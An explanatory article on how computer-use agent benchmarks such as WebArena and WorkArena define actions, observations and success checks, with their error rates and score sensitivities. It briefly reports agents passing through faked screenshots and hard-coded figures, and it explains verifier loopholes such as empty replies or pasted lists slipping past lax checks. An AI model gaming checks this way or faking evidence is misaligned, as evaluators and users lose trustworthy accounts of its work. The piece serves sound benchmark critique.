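# Action spaces and success checks in benchmarks for computer-use agents

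## What a computer-use benchmark consists of

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software on someone's behalf, for example by opening web pages, typing shell commands or moving the pointer around a desktop. It is built on a language model, usually one that can also read images. A benchmark for such agents is a fixed set of tasks. Each task includes a computer in a known starting state, an instruction in ordinary language, and a way to check afterwards whether the agent did what the instruction asked. The main result is nearly always the pass rate, the share of tasks judged successful.

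Pass rates from different benchmarks can rest on very different tests. Some benchmarks give the agent a picture of the screen and a mouse, while others give it a command line. Some check success with a database query, while others use a language model as the judge. What a pass shows about an agent depends on these choices, which are easiest to see by breaking a single attempt into its parts.

### One run, from start to verdict

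The usual description of a run borrows its notation from older work on intelligent agents, and Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, set it out for this field. At time *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ. The state is everything: open windows, files on disk, running processes and, for a website, the records on its server. The agent receives only a partial view of it, the observation *o*ₜ. From that view, the instruction *i* and the history *h*ₜ of what it has seen and done so far, the agent picks an action *a*ₜ:

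*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *i*, *h*ₜ )

Here π, the policy, is a probability distribution over possible actions, and "~" means that the agent draws its action from that distribution. The same agent may therefore act differently in the same situation from one run to the next, which matters for the statistics below. The computer carries out the action, its state changes, and the agent gets a new observation. This repeats until the agent declares itself finished or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of steps allowed. The recorded sequence of observations and actions is the trajectory. After the run, a verifier (a program, a model or a person) decides whether the agent completed the task. The agent's own judgment that it has finished affects this decision only if the verifier relies on it.

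In a small example task, a workbook called budget.xlsx has two sheets, Income and Costs. The instruction is to export the Costs sheet as a CSV file, which is plain text with one line per row and a separator between cells.

Suppose first that the workbook is open in a web spreadsheet and the agent works through a browser. The agent might receive a numbered list of page elements in which 12 is the Income tab, 13 is the Costs tab and 41 is the File menu. It sends `click(13)`, gets a new list, sends `click(41)`, finds a download entry and chooses CSV. After about five steps, the browser saves a file to its download folder. An agent confined to the page can't see that file or open it to check it.

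In a terminal, the agent sees a prompt and whatever text its commands print. The Debian Linux manual page for LibreOffice, a free office suite, lists an option for converting files without opening a window, so the agent can convert a spreadsheet with one command: `soffice --convert-to csv budget.xlsx`. The command doesn't specify which sheet to export, so a careful agent prints the first rows of the result and, if it has exported the Income sheet by mistake, tries again with another option or a few lines of Python.

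On a desktop, the agent gets a screenshot of the spreadsheet program and sends pointer positions and keystrokes. It might click at (212, 1013) to open the Costs tab, press the shortcut for "Save As", type a name, pick "Text CSV" from a list and work through two dialogs. The first click matters because a CSV export keeps only the data on the current sheet, according to LibreOffice's *Opening and Saving Text CSV Files*. An agent that skips it can do everything else correctly and still export the wrong sheet.

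A pass in the terminal version is evidence that the agent knows a command-line option and looks at its own output, but not that it could find a menu.

### What the agent sees

A screenshot has the advantage of working for any program that has a window, but it leaves out whatever isn't on the screen at that moment, such as other sheets or lower rows of a spreadsheet, or a background process. It also doesn't show movement. Most of the systems that Sager and colleagues reviewed take a screenshot only after each action and assume that nothing moves in between. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a desktop benchmark, includes a booking site with a drifting pop-up, where an agent could locate the close button correctly in the screenshot and still miss it because the pop-up had since moved.

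Page structure means the HTML of a web page, or the tree of elements the browser builds from it. It gives exact text and labels, including text a person would have to scroll to, but it is long and full of styling, so developers usually prune it before the model reads it. Which view is more efficient depends on the task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends extracting page text to summarise a Wikipedia article, but taking screenshots to shop for a laptop case on Amazon, where the page structure is enormous.

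An accessibility tree is a text description of the elements on a screen, originally made for screen readers. It typically gives each element a role and a name ("button, Save"), and its quality depends on the labels the software's developers supplied. Sager and colleagues describe the text versions of web and Android screens as fairly consistent, and the Windows equivalent as often incomplete, because desktop programs were built with many different toolkits over several decades. A chart or drawing canvas may appear in the tree as one unlabelled box.

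Terminal text is exact and takes little compute to process, but it doesn't show how anything looks. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is built around this difference between command lines and graphical interfaces. It says that graphical interfaces expose visual and short-lived information, such as layout, dialogs and visual feedback, while command lines expose persistent, structured information, such as source files, settings and logs.

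### What the agent can send

An agent that selects elements by identifier, as in `click(13)`, doesn't have to work out screen coordinates. The target must be on the agent's list of elements, though, so this kind of action works well for web pages but poorly for desktop programs with incomplete accessibility trees or for clicking a point in the middle of a drawing.

A model that uses screen coordinates can click anything visible, but it has to turn "the Costs tab" into a pair of numbers, a step researchers call grounding. Missing by a few pixels can make a run fail even when the plan was sound. Some systems avoid this problem by drawing numbered boxes over the screenshot, so that the model names a box instead of a position. This makes the test easier, which isn't apparent from the pass rate alone. Keyboard shortcuts, where they exist, don't require coordinates, but keystrokes go to whichever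 window has the focus, so an agent that misjudges the focus can type a file name into a spreadsheet cell.

Shell commands handle a thousand files almost as easily as one. They can also bypass an application by writing its output file directly. They are of little use when a task depends on a program that responds only to a pointer, or on judging how an image looks.

Tool calls are named functions with arguments. If a benchmark offered `export_sheet(sheet="Costs", format="csv")`, the agent could complete the export in one call, but whoever wrote the function would have done part of the agent's work. Sager and colleagues regard most such actions as shortcuts that help on narrow benchmarks and do little for general agents. Many models now also send ordinary mouse clicks in the tool-call format, so interpreting a score requires knowing how much one call accomplishes.

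The action space is the set of actions the benchmark allows. If the desktop version of the CSV task also includes a shell, an agent can do the task entirely in the shell, as in the terminal version.

### What the verdict rests on

Verifiers differ most usefully by the evidence they read.

| Evidence | How it would settle the CSV task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | Look for "saved as costs.csv" in the agent's last message | Whether the file exists |
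| Page address | Check that the browser ended on the export page | Whether the agent did anything there |
| Final state | Open costs.csv and compare its cells with the expected ones | How the file came about |
| Test suite | Run a program that loads the file and checks row count and totals | Any requirement without a test |
| Trajectory | Read the recorded steps and screenshots | Anything the record left out |
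| Human judgment | Have a person inspect the file or the record | Little, but people are slow, costly and sometimes disagree |

A state check is a verifier that inspects files, databases or application settings after the agent stops. Anthropic's guide illustrates why benchmark designers like state checks. An agent can end its run with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

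It can be unclear whether a check grades the agent's message or the resulting state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines MedAgentBench, a benchmark built around simulated patient records. Its software reports to the agent that each change to a record succeeded, but it carries out none of them and grades the agent on the request it sent. MedAgentBench's designers documented this simplification in their paper, but not anywhere the agent could read it. A pass on a task that involves changing a record therefore means only that the agent composed the right request.

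A model judge, which is a language model that serves as verifier, usually grades trajectories. Including the trajectory can change a score substantially. When Li and colleagues graded only the finished work, GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of their tasks. When their judge also read the trajectory and gave no credit for tricks such as faked screenshots and hard-coded figures, it passed 33.3%. The lower pass rate depends on a model's judgments, although people reviewed the scoring rules and checked a sample of the verdicts.

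Any verifier can give a false pass, accepting work that doesn't meet the task, or a false failure, rejecting work that does. If the check only confirms that costs.csv exists, an agent that exported the Income sheet passes. False failures can occur when correct files differ. According to LibreOffice's documentation, the export dialog lets the user choose the separator, the character set and whether to quote every text cell, and by default it writes cells as displayed, not as stored. Two people could follow the instruction faithfully and produce files that differ in nearly every line. A verifier that compares the file byte by byte with one expected version will fail at least one of them.

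A broken task is one that nobody can complete as released, for example because the workbook has no Costs sheet. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also counts tasks where the reference answer is out of date or the test environment prevents completion. The standard precaution is for the task's author to supply a reference solution, which shows that the task can be done and that the solution passes the verifier. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's guide suggests suspecting the task when a strong model fails it in every one of many attempts. False failures and broken tasks lower a score and false passes raise it, so a published score may be affected in both directions.

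### The sampling error of a pass rate

Even with perfect verdicts, a pass rate from a limited number of tasks is an estimate. If an agent attempts *n* tasks once each and passes a share *p* of them, the standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and 1.96 times that gives the usual 95% margin. The best result in *OSWorld 2.0* is 20.6% on 108 tasks. The standard error is √(0.206 × 0.794 / 108), or about 3.9 points, and the margin is ±7.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from 13% to 28%. A pass rate of 86% on 361 tasks carries a margin of ±3.6. Most of the difference comes from the number of tasks, and halving the margin takes four times as many. With 108 tasks, a single changed verdict moves the score by almost a full point.

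This margin is calculated as if the tasks were drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones. Benchmark authors don't really choose tasks that way, so the margin is a rough guide to how much the score might change with a different but comparable set.

A score's margin of error is usually smaller if it covers only reruns of the same agent on the same tasks. Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's chance of passing task *i*, and *p* the average of the *p*ᵢ. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) plus the variance of the *p*ᵢ across tasks, and only the first term produces differences between reruns. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to that term. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that two runs of an unchanged setup typically disagreed on 13% of the verdicts on 45 hard programming tasks. Independent runs disagree on task *i* with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1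 − *p*ᵢ), so the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) is about 0.065, and the 95% margin for a rerun is about ±7.4 points. The full margin for 45 tasks and a pass rate near one half is ±14.6 points.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks reduces noise because both face the same easy and hard items, but the reduction is smaller than one might hope. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

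A single run per task also can't distinguish an agent that reliably passes half the tasks from one that passes every task half the time, since both score about 50%. Repeated trials can, but the score then depends heavily on how the trials are summarized. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that passes 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of passing all three trials. By the same arithmetic, its chance of passing at least one is above 98%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that official entries for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 run each task five times.

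### Harness and step budget

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that connects it to the environment, including the prompts, tools and limits. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists what this software controls: what goes into the model's context, how tools run, how to interpret the model's output, when to retry, what to summarise and when to stop. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, though leaderboards and headlines often mention only the model.

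The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. In Li and colleagues' benchmark of 114 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 47 tasks (41.2%) in Claude Code, Anthropic's own command-line agent, 40 (35.1%) in the open-source OpenClaw, and 15 (13.2%) in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The gap between the first two is well within sampling error, but the drop to the third is far outside it. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did better in Codex CLI (35.1%) than in Claude Code (14.9%). All these harnesses had the same add-on for controlling the screen, so the most likely explanation is a mismatch between a model's usual behavior and a harness's conventions. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, reports public Terminal-Bench entries for Claude Opus 4.6 that differ by 20 points or more.

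Two studies of programming tasks, by contrast, found that the harness had little effect on results. Liu and Han ran seven models through three widely used harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many verdicts as rerunning the same one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three models with three harnesses on 642 tasks, attributes 32% of the variation in pass and fail to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. A more varied set of models would presumably raise the model's share.

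These findings conflict less than they seem to. Every harness in the two programming studies gave the model a shell and the same code to work on, so changing the harness changed the wording and bookkeeping but not what the agent could do. Even there, Liu and Han found exceptions with particular pairings of model and harness. OpenCode, an open-source harness, scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model and 14 points above one of them with another. A reader therefore can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount from a score. In computer use, a new harness often changes the action space too. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised the score of the model Qwen 3.7-Plus on *OSWorld 2.0* from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine, with a harness that splits the work between a manager, an executor and an auditor. The setup also gave the model a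 direct command-line channel that the original runs lacked, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each change.

A benchmark also includes a step budget, and what counts as a step varies. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every agent had 500 steps per task. When Claude Opus 4.8 could send several tool calls in one step, it averaged 482 calls in 103 steps per task. When it was limited to one call per step, it averaged 191 calls in 191 steps. It scored 20.6% in the first setting and 18.5% in the second, a difference of about two tasks. The CSV export might take three steps in a terminal and a dozen on a desktop, so with a budget of ten steps, the same model could pass the terminal version and run out of steps on the desktop version.

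## WebArena: copied websites checked by answer, address and page content

WebArena is a set of 812 tasks that an agent carries out in a browser on copies of ordinary websites. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent tested, which used GPT-4, passed 14.41% of the tasks. The best systems now pass more than 70%. Other researchers have since examined the tasks and verdicts in detail and documented how simple checks go wrong.

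### Copies of real sites

Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose four kinds of site: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and the back office of an online shop. All four run on open-source software filled with realistic data. The shop has about 90,000 products, and the forum, a Reddit lookalike, has 127,390 posts. WebArena also includes a map of the northeastern United States, an offline Wikipedia and a few manuals and tools. The agent starts logged in as a user with an existing history, such as a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so a task can be to find out when "I" last bought shampoo.

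Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds the site's program, its database and everything else it needs to run. To reset a site, the tester stops the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. This undoes one run's posts and deletions before the next run starts. Every new copy has the same products and orders, so agents tested a month apart face the same tasks, and a reference answer written in 2023 is still correct. A live shop would change its prices over that time and might block automated visitors.

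WebArena tests agents on copied sites that answer every request properly, though, which real sites don't always do. When *WAREX* added network faults, server errors and unexpected pop-ups to WebArena and two other benchmarks, success rates dropped significantly.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with slots to fill, such as "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one". Some tasks require the agent to find information, some to bring up a particular page, and the rest to change something, for example by writing a post or deleting a review. Results for tasks from the same template may be related, which would widen the margin of error. At a pass rate of 70%, the 95% margin would be ±3.2 points if all 812 tasks were independent. It would be about ±5.8 points if tasks from the same template always passed or failed together, since there would in effect be only 241 tasks. The actual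 margin is between these two figures, because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 often completed one task from a template and failed others. For instance, it could copy a single named code repository to the user's account, but copying all of Facebook's repositories takes many more steps.

### Numbered elements or pixels

At each step the agent sees the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the current tab. The tester chooses whether the agent gets that content as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and whether it includes the whole page or only the visible part.

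The agent can click, hover, type, press key combinations and scroll, imitating a mouse and keyboard. It can also open, close and switch tabs, or go to an address. It identifies an element by screen coordinates or by number, so `click [1582]` clicks the element listed as `[1582] Add to Cart`. The agent ends the run with `stop [answer]`, which includes its reply if the task calls for one.

Zhou and colleagues limited their own agents to 30 steps and gave them the accessibility tree with numbered elements, so the agents could select an element by number without having to locate it on the screen. The agent in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, and scored 58.1% in January 2025.

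### The five checks

Three of WebArena's five checks test the agent's reply. The other two test the browser's final address or the site's content after the agent has finished.

**Exact match** passes a reply only if it is identical to the reference, so it works for short answers in a standard form. One task asks which customer has cancelled the most orders, and the reference is "Samantha Jones". By the strict definition, "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails.

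The **required phrases** check (`must_include` in the software) passes any reply that contains certain strings. For a task that asks who has a given phone number, these are "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". Allowing any wording around them avoids many false failures, but it also lets many replies pass that should fail. An agent would pass if it pasted the whole customer list into its reply, or if it included both strings but said the customer was *not* Sean Miller.

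**Model-graded match** (`fuzzy_match`) sends the question, the reference answer and the agent's reply to GPT-4, with a prompt to grade the reply as if helping a teacher. GPT-4 labels the reply "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns the point. WebArena uses this check where a right answer can take many forms. For example, a task comparing walking and driving times for a trip has the references "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min", and a reply of "2 hours 58 minutes on foot, 21 by car" should pass.

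The **page address** check (`url_match`) compares the browser's final address with an expected one. For the instruction "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", the expected address is the code site's list of merge requests, filtered by the user's name. An agent that ends on that page passes even if it never read the list, while a different address that showed the same requests would fail.

**A program that reads the page** (`program_html`) fetches specific content after the run. Depending on the site, it queries the database, calls the site's API or selects an element from the page with JavaScript. It then checks whether the content matches the expected text exactly or contains the required phrases.

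One task that uses this last check is to post a question about "whether I need a car in NYC". Suppose the agent opens the form for a new post, selects the forum called nyc, writes "Do I need a car in NYC?" in the body, submits it and stops. The verifier looks up the address of the newest post and finds that it contains "/f/nyc", so the post is in the right forum. It then searches the text of the post for "a car in NYC" and finds it, so both conditions hold and the run passes.

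If the agent had written "Do I need a car in New York City?", a person would have been just as satisfied, but the post would have failed the second condition and therefore the whole task. "Nobody should own a car in NYC" would have passed, although it isn't a question. The verifier also doesn't check the rest of the forum, so an agent that deleted one of the user's old posts along the way would get the same verdict as one that didn't.

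### False passes

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known error in WebArena's model-graded check. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, and the judge model marked this correct, although the times add up to only 53 minutes.

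Zhou and colleagues had tested their judge. Its verdict matched theirs on 39 of 40 replies that they checked by hand, and it made no errors on 900 dates and 900 durations written in different formats. But the larger test used randomly chosen wrong answers and only checked whether the judge could tell if two expressions meant the same thing, as "2:58" and "2h58min" do. It didn't cover replies like the airport one, which came in two parts that the judge had to add up before it could compare anything.

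Impossible tasks cause another kind of false pass. WebArena deliberately includes some, such as a request for a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the correct reply is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the judge also accepts an empty reply on these tasks, so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark. This agrees with the original results, whose breakdown by task type implies that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible. The weakest agent that Zhou and colleagues tested, built on Google's text-bison-001, scored 5.05%, which is about five more tasks than an agent that does nothing would pass.

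The impossible tasks also made the first scores very sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 recognised 78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 55% of the feasible ones. Without that instruction, it recognised only 44% of the impossible tasks, but its overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%.

Zhu and colleagues collected such problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of yes-or-no questions for people who build or use benchmarks. One part covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Another covers *outcome validity*, which means that the verdict matches what the agent achieved. A third covers how the benchmark's designers report results. The team applied the list to ten well-known benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven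 and in outcome validity in seven.

WebArena met 4 of the 10 criteria for task validity, 5 of the 10 applicable criteria for outcome validity, and 6 of the 13 for reporting. It has no automatic reference solution to prove that each task can be done. Two people annotated each answer, but nothing else guaranteed that the answers were right. The copied forum can refuse requests that arrive too fast, and the benchmark doesn't handle the interruption, so it may be counted as the agent's failure. Zhu and colleagues' main text faults WebArena for not validating its model judge, but their item-by-item table gives it credit for the validation described above. They estimate that loose phrase matching and the judge together inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

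### False failures

For agents that actually attempt the tasks, errors from failing correct runs seem to be at least as large as those from passing incorrect ones. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a human review of every failed run of GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena, in four set-ups. The reviewers changed a failure to a pass only if the record showed that the agent had met the requirements. They did so for 9 to 14 tasks per set-up, which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Of the 468 recorded failures, 47 (10%) were wrong. Typical cases were a correct answer in an unexpected format and a correct change to the site that the check didn't detect.

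The review covered only failures, so it could raise a score but not lower one. Before review, GPT-5.5 with one form of memory support passed 49 tasks when it had 15 steps and 43 when it had 25. After review, the counts were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent loss from the extra steps came from the verifier.

In a smaller sample of older runs with several models, 5 of 23 recorded WebArena failures were wrong, according to Dong and colleagues.

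### What WebArena Verified changed

In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) kept the copied sites and reviewed all 812 tasks. They rewrote ambiguous instructions, corrected reference answers and replaced the checks, removing phrase matching and the model judge.

The agent now has to reply in a fixed format that states the type of task it carried out (retrieving data, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded, and any data it found. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation gives the example of a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The example agent returns five pairs of month and count, with the months written as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The verifier converts the months to full names in lower case and compares the pairs with the reference. It handles dates, currencies and coordinates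 in a similar way. This method resolves the formatting differences for which the original benchmark needed GPT-4, and it gives the same result every time.

The original used "N/A" for every impossible task, but the new format has separate codes for different reasons, such as when something doesn't exist or the user lacks permission. An empty reply no longer passes. The format also adds a small requirement to label the task type correctly, so an agent that finds the right data but labels the task as navigation will fail. ServiceNow thinks current models rarely have trouble producing valid structured output.

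For tasks that involve navigating or changing a site, the verifier checks a log of the traffic between browser and server. For the instruction "Open my todos page", the log must contain a visit to `/dashboard/todos`, and the agent's reply must report a successful navigation. Checking both prevents a false pass that the original benchmark allowed, in which an agent asked to retrieve data could pass just by reaching the right page. The log is saved after the run, so anyone can rescore old runs after a correction to the checks without starting up the websites.

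A traffic log records only what the browser sent, so checking it can introduce a new kind of error. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that creates the requested forum post through the site's programming interface but is marked as failed because the browser never sends the expected request.

It is hard to say how much these changes affect scores overall. El Hattami and colleagues report about 11% fewer false failures for the one baseline agent they evaluated, which would raise its score. But the stricter checks also remove false passes, which would lower it, and the balance will differ between agents. For example, removing phrase matching would hurt an agent that habitually answers in long, loose sentences. A score on the original therefore can't be converted into a score on the verified version by adding a constant.

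In their revision, El Hattami and colleagues also average results within each template first and then across templates, so that a template with many tasks doesn't count for more, and they add 95% confidence intervals. They also selected a "Hard" subset that is cheaper to run. It has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 in the released version, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), so a score on "WebArena Verified Hard" is of little use unless the version is given.

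### Checks on pictures

All of these checks rely on text. If the task is to put the jacket from a photo into the shopping basket, a program can read the product's name from the page, but it can't check whether the pictured jacket is the right one. VisualWebArena, which Koh and colleagues published in 2024, covers tasks that depend on images. According to Dong and colleagues, its verifier combines the same kinds of answer, address and page checks with visual evidence. A pass can therefore show that the agent recognised something in a picture, which a text-only pass can't. The result is less certain, however, because comparing what two pictures show requires judgment, unlike comparing two month names.

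### Scores now

In October 2026, Steel.dev, a public tracker of agent results, listed WebTactix as the highest entry on the original WebArena, at 74.3%. WebTactix, which runs on the model DeepSeek V3.2, passed 594 tasks. The percentage excludes 13 tasks that the project marked as not applicable, and over all 812 it is 73.2%. *OpAgent* (2026) was second with 71.6%. That system divides the work among several specialised roles, while the single model that its developers trained reached 38.1%, even counting the best of five attempts.

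In Zhou and colleagues' test, five computer science students attempted 170 of the tasks and completed 78.24% of them. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about ±6 points, so the best systems are no longer clearly below the human score. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the instruction or from incomplete work, such as giving only a name when the task asked for a name and an email address. An agent could therefore beat the human score simply by making fewer of these mistakes.

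Even the verifier differs between scores on the original WebArena. Zhou and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more tedious tasks that follows WebArena's protocol, uses GPT-4o. *Surfer 2* (2025) used five copies of GPT-4.1 that voted on each answer, and also gave its agent extra prompts for different categories of task. A gap of two or three points between such scores could come from the grading alone.

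The verified version is better for comparisons, and scores on it are somewhat lower. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% using both page structure and screenshots, according to a blog post by Thuan. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.9% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

Their comparison also shows how much a score can depend on the observation. They ran the same model on the same tasks through four interfaces, each with up to 50 turns. The interface that turns every page into a structured list of contents and available actions scored 67.9%. Two others that let the agent search an accessibility tree with text commands scored 57.5% and 57.8%. The fourth stored pages as cleaned-up text, which often leaves out buttons and form fields, and it scored 26.4%. A reader who saw only the lowest score would badly underestimate what the model can do in a browser.

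WebArena's few sites also leave out most kinds of web software. *WebArena-Pro*, a newer benchmark meant to address this, covers more kinds of applications and tests whether agents can use audio and video on a page.

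## WorkArena: office web tasks checked in the database

WorkArena tests agents on ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for IT support, personnel matters and customer service. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 33 routine office tasks, such as ordering a laptop from the company catalogue or reporting a fault. Many of these tasks create a new record in ServiceNow's database, so the verifier can compare stored fields with expected values instead of interpreting a written answer.

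### 33 tasks and 19,912 instances

As in WebArena, each goal comes from a template, with slots for values such as a product, a quantity or a person's name. Each filled-in version is called an instance. The task of ordering an Apple Watch has only 10 instances, while some forms allow so many combinations that Drouin and colleagues kept a random 1,000. The goal includes every value the agent needs. For example, one goal is to order six units of "Sales Laptop" with Adobe Acrobat, without Photoshop and with a list of extra programs. The agent doesn't have to decide what to order, so a pass is evidence that it can operate the software, but not that it would choose sensibly.

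| Type | Tasks | Instances | What the agent does | What the verifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 12 | 6,900 | Filters or sorts a table | The resulting list in the browser |
| Service catalogue | 9 | 3,550 | Orders equipment with given options | The order in the database |
| Forms | 5 | 5,000 | Creates a record | The new record in the database |
| Dashboards | 4 | 1,862 | Reads values off charts | Numbers and labels in the reply |
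| Menus | 2 | 1,600 | Opens an application or logs in as another user | The page reached or the user logged in |
| Knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | Finds a fact in company articles | The reply, against a list of accepted answers |

WorkArena checks only 14 of its 33 tasks in the database, and it checks the other 19 using the state of the browser or the agent's reply.

Unlike WebArena, WorkArena has a reference solution for every task, which is a program that completes the task through the browser. The demonstration code in ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym* runs this program and then the verifier. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of benchmarks, still criticizes WorkArena for having no automated check that covers every configuration.

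The agent works on a real ServiceNow installation on remote servers. The software is realistic, but according to the review, testers can't restore it to an exact saved state, as they can with WebArena's copied sites. Technical failures can also affect scores. AgentLab, the companion software for running experiments, restarts crashed runs up to three times. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that some errors outside the model's control remained in its tests, and counts those runs as failures.

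### BrowserGym and its adjustable actions

Drouin and colleagues also introduced BrowserGym, the software that connects an agent to WorkArena's browser. It now also runs WebArena and several other benchmarks. BrowserGym carries out every action as Python code that controls the browser through the Playwright library. The tester decides how much of that code the agent may write itself. By default, the agent picks from a list of named actions, and BrowserGym translates each one into Python.

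*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) shows several ways an agent can click the "Upvote" button of a forum post. The agent can send `click("169")` with an element identifier, or `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)` with coordinates. With unrestricted Python, it can write code that finds the form containing the text "17705" and clicks the first button inside. To write code that works, the agent needs some idea of how the page's HTML is organised.

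The tester can also allow tab and navigation actions, such as `new_tab()`, `go_back()` and `goto(url)`, which can change what a task tests. An agent passes WorkArena's menu task if the browser ends at the right application, so an agent that had `goto` and knew the address could pass without opening the menu.

Two agents that both use "coordinate" actions may specify positions differently. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which reuses BrowserGym's actions, takes pixel coordinates from Anthropic and OpenAI models but positions on a grid from 0 to 1000 from Gemini and Qwen models. *ComponentBench* (2026) offers the same tasks with identifiers or with pixels, at one action per step, and also runs them in a separate framework, Browser-Use, which allows up to four actions per step. A budget of 20 steps in Browser-Use therefore allows up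 to 80 actions, so *ComponentBench* treats those results as a reference point rather than a like-for-like comparison.

### One model under different settings

Drouin and colleagues tested GPT-4o with element identifiers only, then again with coordinate actions and every element's position added. Its score fell from 45.5% to 41.2% on WorkArena and rose from 68.2% to 72.6% on MiniWoB, a collection of 125 toy web tasks, some of which require clicking at a point in a drawing. The published standard errors imply a 95% margin for the difference of about ±5.6 points on WorkArena and ±2.8 on MiniWoB, so the gain on MiniWoB is probably real, but the loss on WorkArena could be chance. WorkArena's ServiceNow pages consist mostly of labelled fields and buttons, which an agent can select by identifier alone.

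Switching to code made a much larger difference in *WebChoreArena*. GPT-5 scored 50.0% with BrowserGym's usual actions and 19.6% in the BrowserGym Code variant. Judging by the per-site scores, these were 51 and 20 of the same 102 tasks. The most likely reason is that an agent writing Playwright code has to work out the page's structure, whereas the usual actions come with a ready-made list of elements.

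Changing what an agent observes can change which tasks it passes while barely affecting its overall score. GPT-4o scored 42.7% on WorkArena without screenshots and 41.8% with them. With screenshots, its pass rate rose from 60% to 90% on menu tasks but fell from 77.8% to 65.6% on catalogue orders.

None of the models that Drouin and colleagues tested passed any list-filtering task. They attribute this to an unusual control on the page, but the step limit may also have contributed. The agents had 15 steps, and the reference solutions for five of the six filtering tasks average more than 15 actions. The tasks may still have been possible within the limit, because the reference solutions aren't necessarily the shortest. GPT-4o passed 40% of the form tasks, although the reference solutions for four of the five form tasks also average more than 15 actions.

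### A form, from goal to record

Suppose the goal is to create an incident, which is ServiceNow's term for a reported fault. The short description should be "Email server is down", the caller Maria Lopez, the impact "1 - High" and the assignment group "Network". (This is an invented, shortened example, as the real forms have up to 26 fields to fill.)

The agent sends `fill('a41', 'Email server is down')`. It types the caller's name into the next field, which shows a list of matching people, and clicks the right one. It sends `select_option('a63', '1 - High')` for the impact. The assignment group isn't visible, so the agent opens another tab of the form to find it. Finally, it clicks "Submit".

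The verifier queries the database for the incidents that the agent created and compares their fields with the expected values. If all four match, the run passes. If the impact is wrongly set to "2 - Medium" but the other three fields are correct, the run fails, because WorkArena gives no partial credit. If the agent filled in everything but never clicked "Submit", the query finds no record and the run fails, even though the last screenshot would show a correctly completed form.

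BrowserGym calls the verifier after every action, so a run can end in a pass as soon as the record is correct, even if the agent wouldn't have recognised that the task was finished.

### What a record settles

This comparison is mostly unambiguous. The impact comes from a fixed list, and the caller is a particular person in the system, however the agent spells the name. The description is free text, but the goal gives its exact wording.

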